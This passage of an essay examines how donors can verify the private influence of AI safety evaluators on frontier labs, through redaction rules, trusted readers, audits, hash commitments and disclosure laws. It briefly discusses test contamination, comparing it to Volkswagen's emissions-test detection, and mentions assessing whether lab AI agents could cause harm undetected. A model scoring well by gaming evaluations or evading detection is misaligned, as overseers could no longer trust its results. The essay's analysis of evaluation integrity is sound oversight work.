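*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends giving the lab only a narrowly defined right to redact. The evaluator would keep editorial control and state whether any redaction was material to its conclusions.

Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, propose that evaluators separate what passed, what failed and what they couldn't judge because information was missing. They also propose treating "insufficient evidence" as a valid result, so a lab couldn't improve its verdict by withholding documents. Redaction statements cause little trouble beyond some arguments over wording. But a lab can leave sensitive material out of a report from the start and have nothing to redact, as METR's reviews of Anthropic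 showed.

Many secrets also lose their value with time, so a contract can set a separate expiry date for each. Fernhill and the lab might agree to disclose their relationship on the day the model comes out, the advice six months later and the lab's response after a year. A donor who has to decide this month couldn't wait for these disclosures, but they could check what Fernhill claimed two years ago and adjust how far they trust its current claims.

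Employees will be somewhat less candid under this arrangement. A lab can also defeat it with a clause that postpones the publication date whenever the lab objects, and an organization with a poor record can let the date pass without publishing anything. Publication should therefore be the default, and the donor should write down the date.

### Letting someone else read the file

If the file must stay confidential, several funders can jointly hire a trusted reader, whom the lab allows to see it under an NDA. Based on the earlier illustrative figures, a good reader's verdict should influence a donor much more than Fernhill's word.

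Suppose the reading takes ten days at $1,500 a day, or $15,000 in total. A donor planning to give $5,000 would not pay that much, but ten funders could split the bill and pay $1,500 each.

Security may be a bigger obstacle than money. METR reports in its *Updates* that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in 2026 and later probed its public systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. A reader who kept files from a dozen organizations would be a more tempting target. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material on site, to only part of an auditing team, under a restrictive NDA. That could also reassure the lab's lawyers, because a court may be able to compel disclosure of documents once a lab has shared them, as Charnock and colleagues note.

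Fernhill can still game the reading by choosing what goes into the file. Kalkar and colleagues propose that evaluators write a plan before testing, listing the question and the evidence needed to answer it, and record every later change and request for more information. This would also work for a trusted reader, who could ask for an index of all Fernhill's correspondence with the lab and choose what to read from it. The reader should come from outside Fernhill's circle, and Fernhill should announce each reading to its funders before it starts so that it can't hide an unfavorable one.

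A large funder might prefer to sign its own NDA and read the file itself. This is quicker because its staff can ask exactly what they need to know and don't have to write a report for anyone else. But other donors then see only that the funder made a grant. If the funder reads the file and decides against a grant, the NDA may prevent it from saying that it looked, so other donors learn only of the favorable readings. A funder also has a reason to judge the file generously if it wants to see the lab's files again next year or gets its money from the lab's employees.

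Before signing, the funder should obtain the right to say publicly whether the evidence supports the claim of influence, doesn't support it, or is inconclusive. None of these statements would reveal a trade secret, so a lab that refuses to allow any of them is protecting something other than its technology.

### What an audit would add

Recent proposals for auditing frontier labs would make this sort of confidential reading routine. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to verify labs' safety and security claims using deep access to private information, and to state how confident they are in their conclusions. The lowest of the four levels of assurance they propose matches the best current practice, and they count METR's review of Anthropic's pilot sabotage report among the first examples. At the second level, auditors would see more and rely less on what the company tells them. At the highest,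 auditors could rule out significant deception by the lab. Nobody yet knows how to carry out audits at the top two levels.

Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators work inside labs continuously and publish detailed reports at least quarterly. The evaluators could take serious unresolved concerns to the company's board.

Under both proposals, outsiders would get less than the full record. Kalkar and colleagues set out the most detailed scheme for deciding who sees what:

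- The company and the body that licenses evaluators receive the full report, as does a regulator or court where the company has something to correct.
- Panels that settle disputes receive the parts relevant to their case.
- A business that uses the model learns how it performs in that business's setting, without the developer's secrets.
- Standards bodies and policymakers receive anonymous findings combined from many evaluations.
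- The public receives a structured statement of what the evaluation covered, its result and its limits.

Donors aren't in this scheme, so they would get the public statement. The combined findings might be more useful to donors because they could show which failures recur after evaluators have reported them.

Audits can also make influence harder to measure. Brundage and colleagues argue that labs may fix problems earlier if they expect an independent review. If so, the most useful effect of an audit would leave no trace, because the lab would have fixed the fault before the auditor arrived. Some of the people proposing audits would also benefit from them. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists contributors from the staff of METR and Apollo Research, which might well do some of the auditing. The paper acknowledges the danger of auditors depending on their clients, citing the failures of financial auditors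 at Enron and Wirecard, and recommends a nonprofit body that could hold auditors to account.

### Asking the lab

Only the lab knows what it would have done without Fernhill, so its written confirmation could be the best evidence available. A donor wants the lab to confirm a claim made by the assessor, but in most existing arrangements the assessor checks the lab's claims. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), for example, describes outside assessments as a way to confirm what a lab says about safety.

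Charnock and colleagues come closer to such a check by proposing that each lab publish a follow-up report on which recommendations it will adopt and how, then report its progress periodically. OpenAI did something similar after the fact in its model card for gpt-oss.

A private letter to a donor could be shorter than either. The lab would need to state when it received Fernhill's advice, whether it had already decided what to do, and what it changed. A manager could write this in perhaps an hour, though the lab's lawyers may dislike admitting in writing that its monitoring used to be faulty.

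Labs can abuse such letters, because praise is an easy way to reward an evaluator who causes no trouble. A lab could write warmly about Fernhill and refuse to write about Oakridge, which had criticized it. Donors should therefore give more weight to a letter that also lists advice the lab rejected, and little weight to a lab's refusal to write.

### A sealed, dated document

An organization can also prepare evidence now for a donor to inspect later, by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of a document. For Fernhill it would work like this:

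1. Before the lab decides anything, Fernhill writes down its advice and adds a long random number, so that nobody can recover the text by guessing at it.
2. It runs the file through a hash function such as SHA-256, a public formula that turns any file into a string of 64 characters. Moving a single comma produces a completely different string, and nobody has publicly shown a practical way to make two files with the same one.
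3. It publishes the string somewhere that fixes the date, such as a newspaper advertisement or a public timestamping service.
4. When the secrecy ends, it publishes the original file, including the random number. Anyone can run the formula and check that the strings match.

Publishing the string costs almost nothing and reveals nothing about the advice. Fernhill should still ask a lawyer first, because publication might hint at a relationship that the NDA hides. Fernhill will also need the lab's permission to reveal the file, unless the contract sets a date for its release.

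A match proves that the exact file existed by a certain date, but not that Fernhill sent it, that anyone at the lab read it, or that the lab changed its plans as a result. Fernhill might even have heard about the lab's decision first and then written it up as advice.

Fernhill could also seal many files and open only the flattering ones. If it sealed ten different recommendations, each with a 10% chance of matching what the lab would do anyway, it would have a 65% chance of at least one match. It should therefore number its files and eventually open all of them, including those with advice the lab ignored.

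### Secrets that belong to the evaluator

Fernhill may also have secrets that no lab asked it to keep. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that evaluators need privacy as much as labs do. They call a privacy problem mutual when each side needs information that the other wants to keep private. For instance, an evaluator may need to see how the lab trained its model, while the lab wants to watch the evaluator's activity to make sure it stays within agreed limits.

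A lab that watches a test of its model may see the questions. If they end up in training data, the model can score well without having the ability that the test measures. Even knowing the method may be enough to cheat. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with Volkswagen, whose cars contained software that recognized an official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. A lab wouldn't need to detect tests this way, since it usually knows when they take place and controls the model throughout.

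Evaluators mostly reach unreleased models through the lab's own servers, so they must trust the lab not to record what they do. For this reason, the creators of the ARC-AGI benchmark tested OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" set of problems and withheld another set. Bucknall and colleagues knew of no cryptographic method that could guarantee a lab wasn't recording an evaluator's queries.

There is a decent argument for evaluators sharing their methods with labs. After METR tested an Anthropic model in 2023, Anthropic wrote that it could have helped METR find more if it had known more about METR's approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that a lab can get most of this benefit by giving evaluators more information about the model. They also accept that hidden methods make it harder for the public to judge an evaluator's quality, and suggest that an accreditation body could inspect those methods.

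Some of Fernhill's silence may therefore protect the value of its tests. According to a summary by the UK AI Security Institute, its Canadian counterpart recommends being as open as possible about an evaluation's purpose and methods while withholding sensitive details, such as data on biological weapons or ways around a model's safeguards. Fernhill could follow the same rule. It has no such reason to hide who paid for the test or what share of its past advice labs rejected.

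### What labs have to disclose

In June 2025, METR published *What should companies share about risks from frontier AI models?*, which gives its views on the information outsiders need in order to see those risks. METR's more recent proposal identifies what the public most needs evidence about and suggests how developers could work with METR to produce and share that evidence. The accompanying guides cover whether models are aligned, whether a lab's own AI agents could do serious harm without being caught, and how fast AI is speeding up AI research.

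Governments have asked for less, and mostly about formal evaluations.

| Rule | What labs must disclose about outsiders | Who sees it | Does it reach informal advice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, agreed in Seoul in 2024 | How outsiders help to assess risks and the adequacy of safety policies | The public | Yes, but the commitments are voluntary |
| California's SB 53 | How the lab uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and how far evaluators were involved with each new frontier model | The public | No |
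| Illinois's SB 315 | How the lab uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks | The public | No |
| EU general-purpose AI code of practice | Evaluators' available reports, why the lab chose those evaluators, and whether outside input informed its decision to go ahead | The EU's AI Office; at most a summary for the public | Partly |

Under SB 53, large developers must summarize "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved" in assessing each new frontier model, but a lab could probably do this without naming any of them. Labs may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but they must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The law therefore already requires redaction statements for some of the labs' own documents, and the full text will still exist if an embargo ends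 within five years. But if Fernhill emails a lab comments on a draft safety policy, SB 53 doesn't require the lab to mention them.

Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. California has passed laws to certify verification organizations and register AI auditors, but Kalkar and colleagues note that the certification law doesn't require any lab to use a certified organization.

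The voluntary EU code asks for outside evaluation of the riskiest models, with some exceptions. It also comes closest to covering informal advice. A lab that signs must describe how outside input influences its decisions to proceed with a model, and tell the AI Office whether such input informed a particular decision. If Fernhill's advice had delayed a release, that ought to appear in what the lab reports, though advice that only improved a test might not.

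Donors wouldn't see most of this. The code also has a chapter on technical documentation, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains that labs give these documents to the AI Office and to companies that build on their models, while publishing them is only recommended. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (Belfield, 2025) recounts that in the Seoul commitments, 16 companies promised to give "trusted actors", including their home governments, details they couldn't publish. The AI Office is bound by confidentiality too, which limits what it could tell donors about an evaluator's influence. It also pays METR for technical assistance, so it wouldn't be neutral in METR's case.

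### Measuring private talks

Investors also lobby companies in private, and in *Active Ownership* (2015) the economists Dimson, Karakaş and Li measured the results. They obtained a large investor's confidential records of 2,152 attempts to persuade 613 American companies on environmental, social and governance issues between 1999 and 2009. By the investor's own account, 18% of the attempts succeeded, taking about a year and a half on average.

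In the year after the investor first made contact, the companies' shares did about 2.3 percentage points better than those of similar companies. The difference was about 7.1 points when the talks succeeded, and the market didn't react when they failed.

Researchers can study hidden influence without publishing anyone's letters. The result doesn't prove that the investor caused the improvement, since a well-run company might have agreed to its requests and prospered anyway. But the success rate is a useful warning, because even a large shareholder failed more than four times in five. METR had a higher success rate with its advice on gpt-oss, but OpenAI had asked only for changes it could make quickly.

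A similar study of safety organizations would need complete records, including every failure, and a definition of success fixed in advance. Several organizations would have to take part. If ten of them contributed 20 recommendations each and labs adopted 18%, researchers could estimate the overall rate to within about five percentage points. They couldn't say much about any one organization, which would have only three or four successes. They would also need a substitute for share prices, perhaps ratings of each change's importance by experts who don't know who proposed it.

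The hardest part would be finding out what labs would have done anyway, which an organization could estimate with a small experiment. Fernhill could draw up 20 minor suggestions, publish a fingerprint of the list, send the lab ten chosen at random and hold back the rest for three months. If the lab made six of the changes Fernhill had sent and two of those it hadn't, about four of those six would be due to Fernhill. This would measure influence directly, but 20 suggestions would give only a rough answer, and nobody should hold back a suggestion that concerns an urgent fault.

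### Questions a donor can ask

Most NDAs protect the lab's information and leave an organization free to talk about itself. Fernhill should check its contract before answering, and it can give totals across several labs where a figure for one would reveal too much. A donor could ask:

- Can any company block your conclusions or remove material from your reports, and may you tell readers when it does?
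- How much of your money, computing power and free model access comes from AI companies or their employees? Does anyone on the project own shares in a lab or have a job offer from one?
- When do your confidentiality obligations end, and when did you last ask a lab for permission to say more?
- What share of your advice did labs reject last year, and how much of it did you record before they decided?
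- How many outsiders have read your confidential evidence, and did any of them decline to support your account?
- Will you ask the lab to admit a reader of our choice, or to confirm in writing when it received your advice and what it changed?
- Would you answer these questions in the same way if you had no secret work at all?
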